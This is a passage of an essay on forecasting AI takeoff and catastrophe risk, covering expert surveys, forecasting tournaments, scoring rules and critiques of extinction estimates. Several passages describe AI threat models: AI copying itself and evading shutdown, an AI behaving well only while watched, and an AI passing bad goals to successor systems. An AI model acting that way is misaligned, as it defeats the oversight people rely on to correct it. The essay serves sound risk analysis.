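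Her forecasts for later dates help show which reason she is relying on. Suppose she thinks a takeoff by 2030 would eventually cause a catastrophe 20% of the time, but that only one in twenty of those catastrophes would happen by 2030. That gives the 1% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if there is a takeoff. But if the rest would happen by 2050, her overall chance of catastrophe by 2050 must be at least 30% × 20%, or 6%. The panel's median expert put that chance at 2%. Someone who accepts the 2% and also gives a 30% chance of takeoff by 2030 can put the chance of catastrophe by 2050, given such a takeoff, at no more than 2% ÷ 30%, or 6.7%. Delay can explain a low forecast for 2030, but someone whose forecasts stay low for every later date must also have some confidence in control or intervention.

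The same test can be tried on the panel itself. Its median expert gave catastrophe by 2030 a 1% chance if AI progress is rapid and 0.08% if it is slow, and a 2025 report on the panel gave a figure of 23% for the rapid scenario. Weighting the two risks by 23% and 77% gives 0.29%, close to the 0.3% that the experts gave overall.

The match means very little. A reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP*, a post about the panel, argued that the 23% was the share of panellists that the average expert expected to pick the rapid scenario, in 2030, as closest to the truth, rather than the probability of rapid progress. The institute reworded its report accordingly. An expert could be sure that AI will fall short of the rapid scenario and still expect 23% of colleagues to pick it. The calculation also treats everything short of rapid progress as slow, and it combines medians that may come from different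 people. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the institute asked panellists in 2026 when they expected rapid progress. A proper test would compare each panellist's answer with their own estimate of risk.

### Mismatched dates, events and people

A 10% risk over ten years implies a much higher yearly risk than a 10% risk over 75 years. If the risk is the same every year, it is 1.05% per year in the first case (1 − 0.9^(1/10)) and 0.14% in the second (1 − 0.9^(1/75)). Hubinger's "more than 10%" within a decade is therefore at least seven times as high, per year, as a forecast of 10% by 2100. If a yearly risk of 1.05% continued for 75 years, the total risk would be about 55%.

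Few people who worry about takeoff expect the yearly risk to stay constant. Someone who expects a takeoff in 2028 may put most of the danger in the next few years and very little in the 2080s, because by then either the disaster will have happened or people will have learned to control AI. The yearly rate is useful for comparing two forecasts, but extending it to another period can produce a number the forecaster would reject.

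The ratio between estimates of catastrophe and extinction also varies among forecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction, a ratio of four. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%, a ratio of more than five. Comparing the superforecasters' chance of catastrophe with the experts' chance of extinction makes the two groups seem to nearly agree, but the experts' figure was at least five times as high on each question.

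People also combine one person's takeoff forecast with another's risk forecast, which can produce an estimate that neither person made. Scott Alexander's estimates imply about a 12% chance of a hard takeoff by 2034, and Hubinger puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more over roughly the same period. Dividing 10% by 12% suggests that a hard takeoff would have more than an 80% chance of killing everyone. But Hubinger may think a hard takeoff is far more likely than Alexander does, or that extinction could happen in other ways.

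Borrowing a number can be reasonable if done with care. Someone might trust engineers about how fast AI will improve and historians about how governments respond to emergencies. The historians would then need to estimate how dangerous a takeoff would be if the engineers were right, rather than report how worried they are now.

### Asteroids, volcanoes and AI

Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* has the best-known comparison of AI with other threats. Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, meaning extinction or some other permanent destruction of humanity's prospects:

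| Cause | Chance in the next hundred years |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All natural causes together | 1 in 10,000 |
| AI that does not share human values | 1 in 10 |

On these figures, AI is a thousand times as dangerous as nature and a hundred thousand times as dangerous as asteroids. But the rows rest on very different kinds of evidence. The estimate for asteroids is close to a frequency, because astronomers have counted the large asteroids that come near the Earth and tracked most of their orbits, and geologists can date old craters.

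There is also a simple check on the total for natural causes. Humans have survived for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1 in 100 chance of wiping them out each century, the chance of surviving that long would be 0.99^2000, about two in a billion. At 1 in 10,000 per century it would be 82%. So the natural risk can't plausibly be anywhere near 1 in 100, whatever anyone believes about volcanoes. (Only survivors can do this calculation, which weakens it somewhat, but other mammal species have also typically lasted far longer than a few thousand years.)

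Those 2,000 centuries contain no superintelligent AI, so they put no such limit on the risk from it. Ord's 1 in 10 is a credence based on arguments about how AI might develop and how people would respond. Forecasters can also start from a record of similar events, and *Forecasting AI Overview* describes using past catastrophes and extinctions in this way. But the resulting estimate depends heavily on which past events they count as similar.

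Comparing the rows is still reasonable when deciding what to work on. If Ord's figure for AI were a hundred times too high, the risk would be 1 in 1,000, still ten times the figure for all natural causes. But his AI estimate could be wrong by more than a factor of a hundred, which is probably not true of the asteroid estimate, and more counting of the kind astronomers do won't fix that.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

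In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out whether forecasters' large disagreements about AI are about takeoff or about what follows it. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find what would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results. The institute recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two subject experts) and 11 people who were worried about AI, mostly through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder.

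The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse so severe that for a million years the population stayed below one million or yearly output stayed below $1 trillion. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants argued on a forum and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's position.

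Neither group's estimates changed much. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of that fall had little to do with the sceptics. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the way governments and the public had begun to respond to AI after the release of GPT-4.

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for questions that events would settle by 2030, and turned the best into forecasts. One of the most useful was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade being shut down. The answers of one worried participant, whom the researchers call Yael, follow the formula at the start of this section:

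31.5% × 30.5% + 68.5% × 19.4% = 22.9%

Yael gave the finding a 31.5% chance, and put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 30.5% if the finding occurred and 19.4% if it didn't. "Blake", a sceptic, gave the finding a 15% chance, but it would have raised Blake's estimate of the risk only from 0.196% to 0.22%. Learning whether the finding occurred would, on average, narrow the gap between their risk estimates by only about one percentage point out of almost 23, or roughly 5%.

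The group medians suggest why near-term questions explain so little of the gap. The worried group gave the METR finding a 25% chance and the sceptics gave it 1%. If the sceptics adopted the worried group's 25% but still put the risk at 1% if the finding occurred and 0.1% if it didn't, their overall estimate would rise to about 0.3%. If the worried group instead adopted the sceptics' 1%, its estimate would fall from 25% to about 23%. These calculations are rough because they treat each group's medians as one person's views, but exchanging forecasts about AI's abilities would leave nearly all of the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the researchers were exploring a similar measure, which they call counterpart credences.

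Another question, closer to a hard takeoff, was whether the computing power needed to match the best result on a leading benchmark would fall a hundredfold within one month by 2030. Both groups tended to see this as a sign that AI could improve itself. The worried group gave it a 16.5% chance and said that its risk estimate would fall from 25% to about 23% if it didn't happen. These figures imply an estimate of about 35% if it did. Such fast progress would therefore make this group more worried, but the group saw most of the risk in futures without it.

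Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with the sceptics giving this a 90% chance and the worried group 88%. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected that many important jobs would still need people, that robotics would progress slowly, and that people might decide not to use the most powerful systems widely.

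The two groups also started from different precedents. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group pointed out that large mammals died out on most continents as humans spread around the world. The worried group also put more trust in arguments with many steps. A commenter on the institute's summary suggested that this might simply follow from their position, since someone who predicts a break with history has to explain how it would happen, while a sceptic can point out that it never has.

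The adversarial collaboration chose its 22 participants because they disagreed, so their answers can't show how common either view is. But Koçak and colleagues found a similar pattern across the 209 conclusions about existential risk in their podcast study. The two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes, and seldom about present facts. This suggests that evidence could settle the dispute, but the adversarial collaboration is less encouraging, because for each group the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds.

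### What AI models forecast

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began collecting forecasts from AI models instead of people. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a dashboard that reruns these forecasts every week. Each model searches the web, chooses what to read, and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The dashboard takes the median of four models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.

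The forecasts from 10 September cover several deadlines for an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity. This makes it possible to calculate how the yearly risk changes over time:

| Period | Chance of AI catastrophe by the end of the period | Average yearly chance during the period |
|---|---|---|
| First 12 months | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Then until the end of 2030 | 0.47% | 0.14% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 6% | 0.29% |
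| 2051 to 2100 | 12.3% | 0.14% |

The yearly risk is highest between 2031 and 2050. Spreading the 12.3% evenly over the years to 2100 would give about 0.18% a year, 18 times the models' forecast for the first 12 months.

The models also forecast the best AI's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index in March 2027. The institute then asked each model to suppose that progress had been faster than expected and the score had reached the 75th percentile of that model's forecast. The institute reports that the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%. But a 75th-percentile score has a one in four chance of being exceeded and is far from a hard takeoff, so the factor can't show how much a hard takeoff would raise the models' estimates.

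AI models have recently matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark, so their estimates deserve some attention. But the four estimates aren't independent, because OpenAI made two of the models, Anthropic made the other two, and all four can find the human experts' forecasts online. Their estimates for 2050 still ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Less than two weeks after launch, Harford gave the dashboard's figure for 2050 as under 5%. If that reflects a weekly update, the forecast had moved by at least a percentage point, and it is hard to think of any news from those two weeks that would justify such a change.

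### Why speed might be dangerous

Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a few reasons to think that faster self-improvement would raise the risk. His most general worry is that it would speed up the things that create danger more than the things that reduce it. Automated researchers could work on safety too, and if AI made capabilities and safety research both ten times as fast, safety research would keep pace. But parliaments and courts would not speed up that much. In the two years it might take to pass a law, AI developers would make as much progress as they used to make in twenty.

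Larger jumps between models also leave fewer chances to learn from mistakes. If a company trains a new model every two months, a one-year takeoff includes about six models and a five-year takeoff about thirty. People can study what goes wrong with each model while it is still too weak to do much harm. Studying weak models helps only if they fail in the same ways as strong ones. An AI that behaves well because it would otherwise be caught might pass every test, then behave differently once it was powerful enough.

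Another reason is the gap between companies. A lead of a few months matters little at the ordinary pace of research, but it can amount to years of progress once research speeds up. One company or country might then be able to impose its will on everyone else. It is less clear whether this makes extinction more likely. A single failure or bad decision would be far more serious, but there would be fewer developers who could cause one.

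Ord's remaining worry is that one AI with bad goals could deliberately pass them on to every later system. This has more to do with automation than with speed, because an AI that writes its successor over two years has the same opportunity as one that does it in two weeks. Speed makes it worse mainly by giving people less time to inspect the work. A company that insisted on thorough checks between generations would remove much of this danger and also slow the takeoff.

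There is little numerical evidence for this, because most surveys measure something other than takeoff speed. The institute's expert panel gave higher risks for a future in which AI matches the best humans by 2030, but that scenario concerns how early AI reaches that level. An expert who imagined the slow scenario could still expect a hard takeoff in 2045. The dashboard's factor of 1.42 likewise depends on how capable AI is on a particular date. The worried group's risk estimate rose from about 23% to 35% on the condition of a hundredfold efficiency gain within a month. That is closer to a measure of speed, but the estimate comes from 11 people in 2023.

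### How a slow takeoff could end badly

A slower takeoff gives people more time to make AI safer, which helps only if they use it, and it also exposes them to the danger for longer. A one-year takeoff with a 10% risk is less dangerous than a twenty-year takeoff with a 1% risk each year, which adds up to about 18%. The slow takeoff is safer only if the yearly risk starts low enough or falls as people learn.

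Some dangers from AI don't require a takeoff. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. That rose to 1.5% if AI reached certain skill levels, such as matching teams of experts at solving virology problems. Over ten years, these rates give a 3% and a 14% chance of such an epidemic. An epidemic of that size would fall far short of extinction, but the forecast shows how AI could raise the risk of disaster without surpassing people at everything. During a slow takeoff, many groups might have such AI for years before anyone had a superintelligence that could help defend against them.

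People could also lose control of AI gradually. A company might let AI run its supply chain because its competitors do, a ministry might let AI draft its policies, and an army might let AI choose how to respond to threats that move too fast for its officers. Each step is useful and most people can see the results, so it may never feel like an emergency. After twenty years, nobody may understand these systems well enough to run the economy without them. This wouldn't necessarily lead to extinction, and people might well notice and reverse it. But a slow takeoff doesn't guarantee that they would, and gradual changes can be hard to reverse because so many people come to depend on them.

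The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration took long-run dangers quite seriously, giving a median 30% chance of a severe outcome from AI within a thousand years, against 40% for the worried group. Severe outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a very low level of human wellbeing. The worried group expected most of the danger before 2100, with a median of 35%. The sceptics' medians were only 7.6% for the period before 2100, 12% for the following century, and 20% for the eight centuries after that. (These three figures add up to almost 40% instead of 30% because the medians for separate periods don't have to sum to the median for the whole.) One sceptic said their view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

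Participants disagreed about whether explosive economic growth would be dangerous. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how a year of more than 15% growth in world output before 2070 would change the risk of existential catastrophe. Ten of the 22 thought it would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four thought it would make no difference. Most of those who expected lower risk were in the worried group. One argument for lower risk was that people could get such growth from AI only if they had found ways to control it.

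Slowing a hard takeoff may be worthwhile even if a soft one can also end badly. Suppose Dina now separates soft takeoffs from futures with no takeoff. She keeps her 10% chance of a hard takeoff, with a 30% risk of extinction. She gives a soft takeoff a 50% chance with a 5% risk, and no takeoff a 40% chance with a 0.1% risk. Her total risk is 5.5%, and soft takeoffs account for almost half of it. If a policy turned half of the hard takeoffs into soft ones, her total would fall to about 4.3%. The same policy would raise her total if she thought soft takeoffs were more dangerous than hard ones.

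## How to judge a probability for an event that has never happened

All of Dina's totals depend on the 10% chance she gives a hard takeoff within ten years. She can't have got that number by counting past takeoffs, because there haven't been any, but it still commits her to certain things.

She should think a bet at the same odds is fair. If a hard takeoff would win her $90 and its absence would cost her $10, she should be equally happy to take either side. (Few people would really make this bet, because nobody knows what money would be worth after a hard takeoff.)

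She also has to lower her estimate as the deadline approaches. Suppose she spreads the 10% evenly over the ten years, and five years pass with no takeoff and no other relevant news. Her probability for the remaining five years should then be 5% ÷ 95%, or about 5.3%. If there is still no takeoff by 2036, she can say "10% within ten years" again, but that would be a new forecast, and her record would still include the old one, with the outcome that the event didn't happen.

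We would learn very little about her judgement from that single entry, because she already thought a takeoff unlikely. She is committed to being calibrated, which means that about one in ten of the events she gives a 10% chance should happen.

### Keeping score

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being useful. Suppose Greta and Hugo forecast the same ten elections, and the government won five. Greta gave the government a 50% chance every time, so she was well calibrated, but her forecasts didn't help anyone tell which elections it was more likely to win. Hugo gave it an 80% chance in five elections, of which it won four, and a 20% chance in the other five, of which it won one. He was just as well calibrated, and his forecasts were much more informative.

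The Brier score captures this difference. For each forecast, subtract the probability from the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. Greta is off by 0.5 every time, so she scores 0.25. Hugo is off by 0.2 eight times and by 0.8 twice:

(8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) ÷ 10 = 0.16

Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, report a score of 0.101 for the best AI model they had tested on real events. Someone would get about the same score by always giving a 68% chance to the answer that turned out to be right.

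Some tournaments instead use the logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. The two scores differ most at the extremes. If someone gives an event a 0% chance and it happens, the Brier score for that question is 1, the worst possible. The logarithmic score is infinitely bad, so no later success can make up for it.

### Why small probabilities resist testing

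Suppose one person gives an AI catastrophe a 0.1% chance in the next ten years, another gives it 1%, and the ten years pass without one. The first person had given this outcome a 99.9% chance and the second 99%, so the evidence favours the first estimate by a factor of 0.999 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.009. Someone who had found the two estimates equally believable should now give the first a 50.2% chance of being the better one.

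Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 330 independent cases, all of them safe. At ten years each, that is 3,300 years, and AI is unlikely to stay the same for that long. A single catastrophe would be much more informative, favouring the second person by ten to one. But if the event is extinction, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Harford makes this point about Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research made forecasting tournaments famous. Tetlock's remedy for vague predictions was to define the event, set a deadline and wait for the result.

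A forecast near 50% is far easier to test. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. If one person says 50% and a sceptic says 5%, the arrival of such AI by then would favour the first person by ten to one, while its absence would favour the sceptic by 0.95 ÷ 0.5, or 1.9 to one. It would take about 70 safe decades to favour a risk of 0.1% per decade over one of 1% as strongly as that absence favours the sceptic.

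One miss would still not refute the group. The evidence would favour the sceptic by more than 20 to one only after five independent misses of this kind. The forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so if one occurs, the forecast no longer applies and should not count as a miss. To avoid a dispute with their critics in 2028, the forecasters should decide in advance whether a delay like Anthropic's postponement of its next flagship model would count as such a slowdown.

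### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base decisions on estimates of extinction risk from AI. They published the essay in 2024 and reissued it in October 2026, when such estimates had become prominent in public debate. They consider the usual ways a forecaster could convince a sceptic that a probability is right, and find that none of them works for extinction.

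Most risk estimates come from counting similar past cases, which statisticians call a reference class. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. The result might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they choose, but that is accurate enough for setting prices. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. Before 2015 no country had left the eurozone, but Tetlock suggested treating a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps us judge whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Deaths caused by AI so far don't help either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*,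 titotal points out that a trend line through them would probably give a tiny risk, but only for present technology.

The same problem affects takeoff. A rule from the mathematician Laplace estimates the chance of an event that has never happened, assuming complete ignorance about its yearly chance. After n years without the event, the chance that it happens in the next ten years is 10 ÷ (n + 11). The result depends almost entirely on when the count starts, which the rule doesn't specify. If we count from Good's 1965 paper, n is 61 and the chance of a takeoff is about 14%. If we count from the beginning of farming some 12,000 years ago, it is 0.08%. The earlier date seems unreasonable because nobody could have built AI in the Bronze Age, but 1965 may also be too early.

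Theory can sometimes replace past cases. No asteroid has ended a civilisation, but scientists can use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. There is no comparable theory of how people and institutions would handle superintelligence. Theory helps somewhat more with takeoff, because economists have equations for research whose results aid further research, but nobody has yet measured the inputs well enough to say whether growth would accelerate.

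That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which varies enormously from one forecaster to another. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts gave at least a 12% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave it almost no chance. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the estimates of these two groups still differed by a factor of at least 100 after months of debate. They also read the participants' written reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer about superintelligent AI.

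### Could a track record help?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good record can justify trusting one forecaster's judgement over another's on very unlikely events. In their thought experiment, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another knows it too but never gives a probability below 1%. The first is better, but if the two forecast different sets of events, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show this with 95% reliability using the logarithmic score, and around a trillion using the Brier score. This is because their forecasts differ only slightly, and only on the 1% of events whose true probability is below 1%, while luck affects their scores on every question.

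Much of this difficulty comes from giving the two forecasters different questions. If both answered the same ones, luck would affect their scores equally wherever their forecasts agreed. Roughly 100,000 questions would then be enough, and only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a probability below 1%. So a tournament that asked only about such unlikely events could expose the flaw with about 1,000 independent questions. Organisers could find that many about bankruptcies, floods or plane crashes, but not about human extinction. A forecaster who did well on plane crashes might also know nothing about AI.

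Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the numbers are too high. Calling an event impossible can ruin a forecaster's score if it happens, so forecasters with a wide range in mind have a reason to report the upper end. A high number isn't necessarily an exaggeration, though. Suppose someone thinks there is a one in ten chance that the risk is 10%, and otherwise thinks it is 0.01%. Their overall probability is then about 1%, a hundred times the figure they think most likely. The 1% follows from what they believe and would give them the best expected score, but almost all of it comes from a guess that the higher figure has a one in ten chance of being right.

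Many readers will also misjudge what a probability means. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she gave AI doom only a 15% chance. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower. They conclude that people express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then interpret as vague fears again.

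In the preface to the new edition, Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't think forecasters mean to mislead anyone. They also don't object to forecasting in general. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, and both think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful because people can check them.

### The probability inside a decision

One reply is that nobody who makes a decision can avoid estimating probabilities. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) points out that every decision contains an implicit forecast. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and halve the chance of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. On average, the rule is worth its cost if the chance of the disaster is above 0.2%. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower. If its ministers say that nobody can know the chance, they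 are still relying on an estimate, but one that is harder to criticise because they haven't stated it.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that probabilities let us see who has been consistently right about AI progress. This is true for milestones, as Narayanan and Kapoor agree, but no one can build a track record of predicting extinction.

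Narayanan and Kapoor have a better answer to the argument about decisions. They want governments to choose policies that would help across a wide range of risk levels, even if the risk is negligible, so that governments don't need an exact number. They also think that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that a forecaster's hunch is not one. For example, a rule against releasing AI models openly would heavily burden particular companies and researchers, who could fairly ask where the number came from.

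But Narayanan and Kapoor also make a forecast when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. As a reader commented under the essay, uncertainty applies to both sides. Their forecast has no reference class either, so it needs a justification if extinction estimates do.

The safety rule example shows that each side is partly right. If credible estimates run from 0.01% to 10%, they aren't enough to decide whether to adopt the $10 billion rule, because its break-even point of 0.2% lies inside that range. Quoting the median as if it were a measurement would hide this. But a rule that achieved the same for $100 million would break even at 0.002%, so it would be worth adopting at every estimate in the range. Whether an unreliable estimate is good enough depends on the decision, so it helps to work out the break-even point before arguing about the estimate.

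Takeoff forecasts can still be tested. People can check whether AI has automated AI research by the forecast date, and they could observe how long a takeoff lasted if one began. Only forecasts of the last step, from takeoff to extinction, can never have a track record. It would therefore be a mistake to dismiss a takeoff forecast with arguments that apply only to extinction, or to trust someone's extinction estimate because their takeoff forecast came true.

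### How forecasts of AI progress have done

The best evidence on forecasters comes from questions that have since been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* grades 38 of the 172 questions from 2022. Three of the 38 were about AI's scores on tests, and a fourth was about a gold-medal performance by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes of these four questions a 9.7% chance, and experts in the field had given them 24.6%.

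Language models improved faster than people expected, which affected all four surprises, so they are not independent failures. The forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and far more removal of carbon dioxide from the air than the world achieved. Over all the questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both were much more accurate than members of the public, but individually they failed to beat two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue.

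More recent forecasts of AI progress also tended to be too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and someone who expected their six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done well.

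Todd's forecasts were among the higher ones, but some were still far too low. One mistake was to expect progress halfway between the old trend and the faster one that had begun in 2024, when the faster trend continued. Another was to treat a rise in a test score from 10% to 12% as equal to a rise from 2% to 4%, although only the second doubles the score. Todd reports greater accuracy after correcting both mistakes.

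Forecasters did better in a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 (2022 tournament) | 2.3% chance from superforecasters, 8.6% from experts | It did, in July 2025 |
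| Cost of green hydrogen in 2024 (2022 tournament) | $4.50 a kilogram from superforecasters, $3.50 from experts | $7.50 |
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 (Epoch AI's survey) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September |
| Best Cybench score by the end of 2025 (Epoch AI's survey) | 62% | 82% |
| METR's time horizon at 80% reliability by the end of 2026 (most forecasters, according to Todd) | 3 hours | Reached in April |
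| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in AI Impacts' survey expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted such progress, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy."

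AI researchers have sometimes forecast more accurately. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared AI Impacts' 2016 survey with events about six years later and concluded that the experts' expectations had been about right overall. Todd's results come from a period of unusually fast progress, when anyone who forecasts from past trends will look too cautious. The same people may look too bold if progress slows in 2028.

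### Grading AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario contains enough numerical predictions to check. When the AI Futures Project graded it in early 2026, progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gave 75%, largely because many of them were about computing power. At 65%, the takeoff that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. Todd cites a later range of 70% to 90%, which makes the scenario one of the more accurate forecasts of the period. Its revenue forecast was too low, with the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

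The group gave itself its lowest mark, 17%, for its forecast of how much AI speeds up AI research, the quantity that matters most for takeoff. In replies to an article in the newsletter Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo and Lifland explained that they had since lowered their estimate of this speed-up for early 2025. They now put the whole trend lower, but its slope was about what they had expected. The explanation is reasonable, but nobody can observe the speed-up directly, so they were comparing their old guess with their new one, and someone else should grade such forecasts.

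Another reader of that article objected that AI 2027 contains two stories. In the first, AI improves in familiar ways until early 2027, and in the second it suddenly takes over most office work. The grades so far cover only the first story.

### Earlier deadlines

People have predicted the arrival of superhuman AI for decades. In 1965, Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist by the end of the century. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, predicted in 1993 that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Around 2001, Yudkowsky, who argued for a hard takeoff on early online forums, expected his own institute's AI to surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

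The forecasts by Good and Yudkowsky were wrong. Vinge's thirty-year deadline passed in 2023 without superhuman AI, but his wider range has not yet ended. If Lifland and colleagues are right about the next few years, that range will have been a very good forecast.

These failures are a reason to distrust confident dates, especially dates within the forecaster's own career. They are weaker evidence that takeoff will never happen, because the earlier deadlines would have failed even if takeoff comes in 2035. Forecasters in 2026 can also point to AI that already does much of the coding at AI companies, whereas Vinge relied largely on trends in computer hardware and Yudkowsky on a project that had hardly begun. A sceptic who cites the old predictions should therefore also explain why the newer evidence doesn't matter.

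### From near questions to far ones

The organisers of the 2022 tournament hoped that accuracy on short-range questions would show whose long-range forecasts to trust. They divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and the most accurate forecasters were about as worried about extinction as the least accurate.

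The experts' better forecasts of AI progress are not a good reason to think their higher estimates of extinction risk are closer too, because predicting how well AI will do at mathematics takes a different skill from judging what people would do with very powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The record on elections would not convince anyone that the aliens were coming.

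Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people with good records of forecasting AI earned them mainly by taking steady trends in AI's abilities seriously, even when the result sounded like science fiction. Nardo thinks politics, economics and culture will increasingly determine how AI turns out, and the same people have been worse at forecasting those. Forecasters can't predict whether a government will step in by extending a trend line.

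Superforecasters' skill is also unproven for forecasts ten years ahead. The best-known evidence of their skill comes from questions about the following year. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study led by the psychologist Barbara Mellers found that they could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, likewise considers excellent forecasters an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

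Near-term accuracy should carry the most weight at the first step of the takeoff argument. If someone has predicted AI's coding ability well for five years, their forecast of when an Automated Coder will arrive deserves attention. Their record is less relevant to their forecast of how fast AI would improve after that, because no one has observed that stage, and it is very weak evidence that they can predict whether people would survive.

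### What AI forecasters can add

AI systems have recently become good forecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's test of predictions about real events. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth.

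Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the AI systems were compared with an extrapolation. Good Judgment employs superforecasters and has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the problem and planned a new round for the autumn. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, notes that many claims of parity come from testing AI on questions whose answers were already known. ForecastBench includes questions with deadlines up to ten years away, but Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* explains that the benchmark can score them only once they have an answer. The results so far therefore come mainly from the questions with the shortest deadlines.

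For takeoff, it hardly matters whether AI forecasters have matched the best human forecasters or are still slightly behind, because the best humans have predicted AI progress badly. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls the field an anomaly because methods that work well elsewhere seem to fail there. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters, both human and AI, gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Some of the experts he consulted doubted that the pattern was real, and a few unlucky years could produce it.

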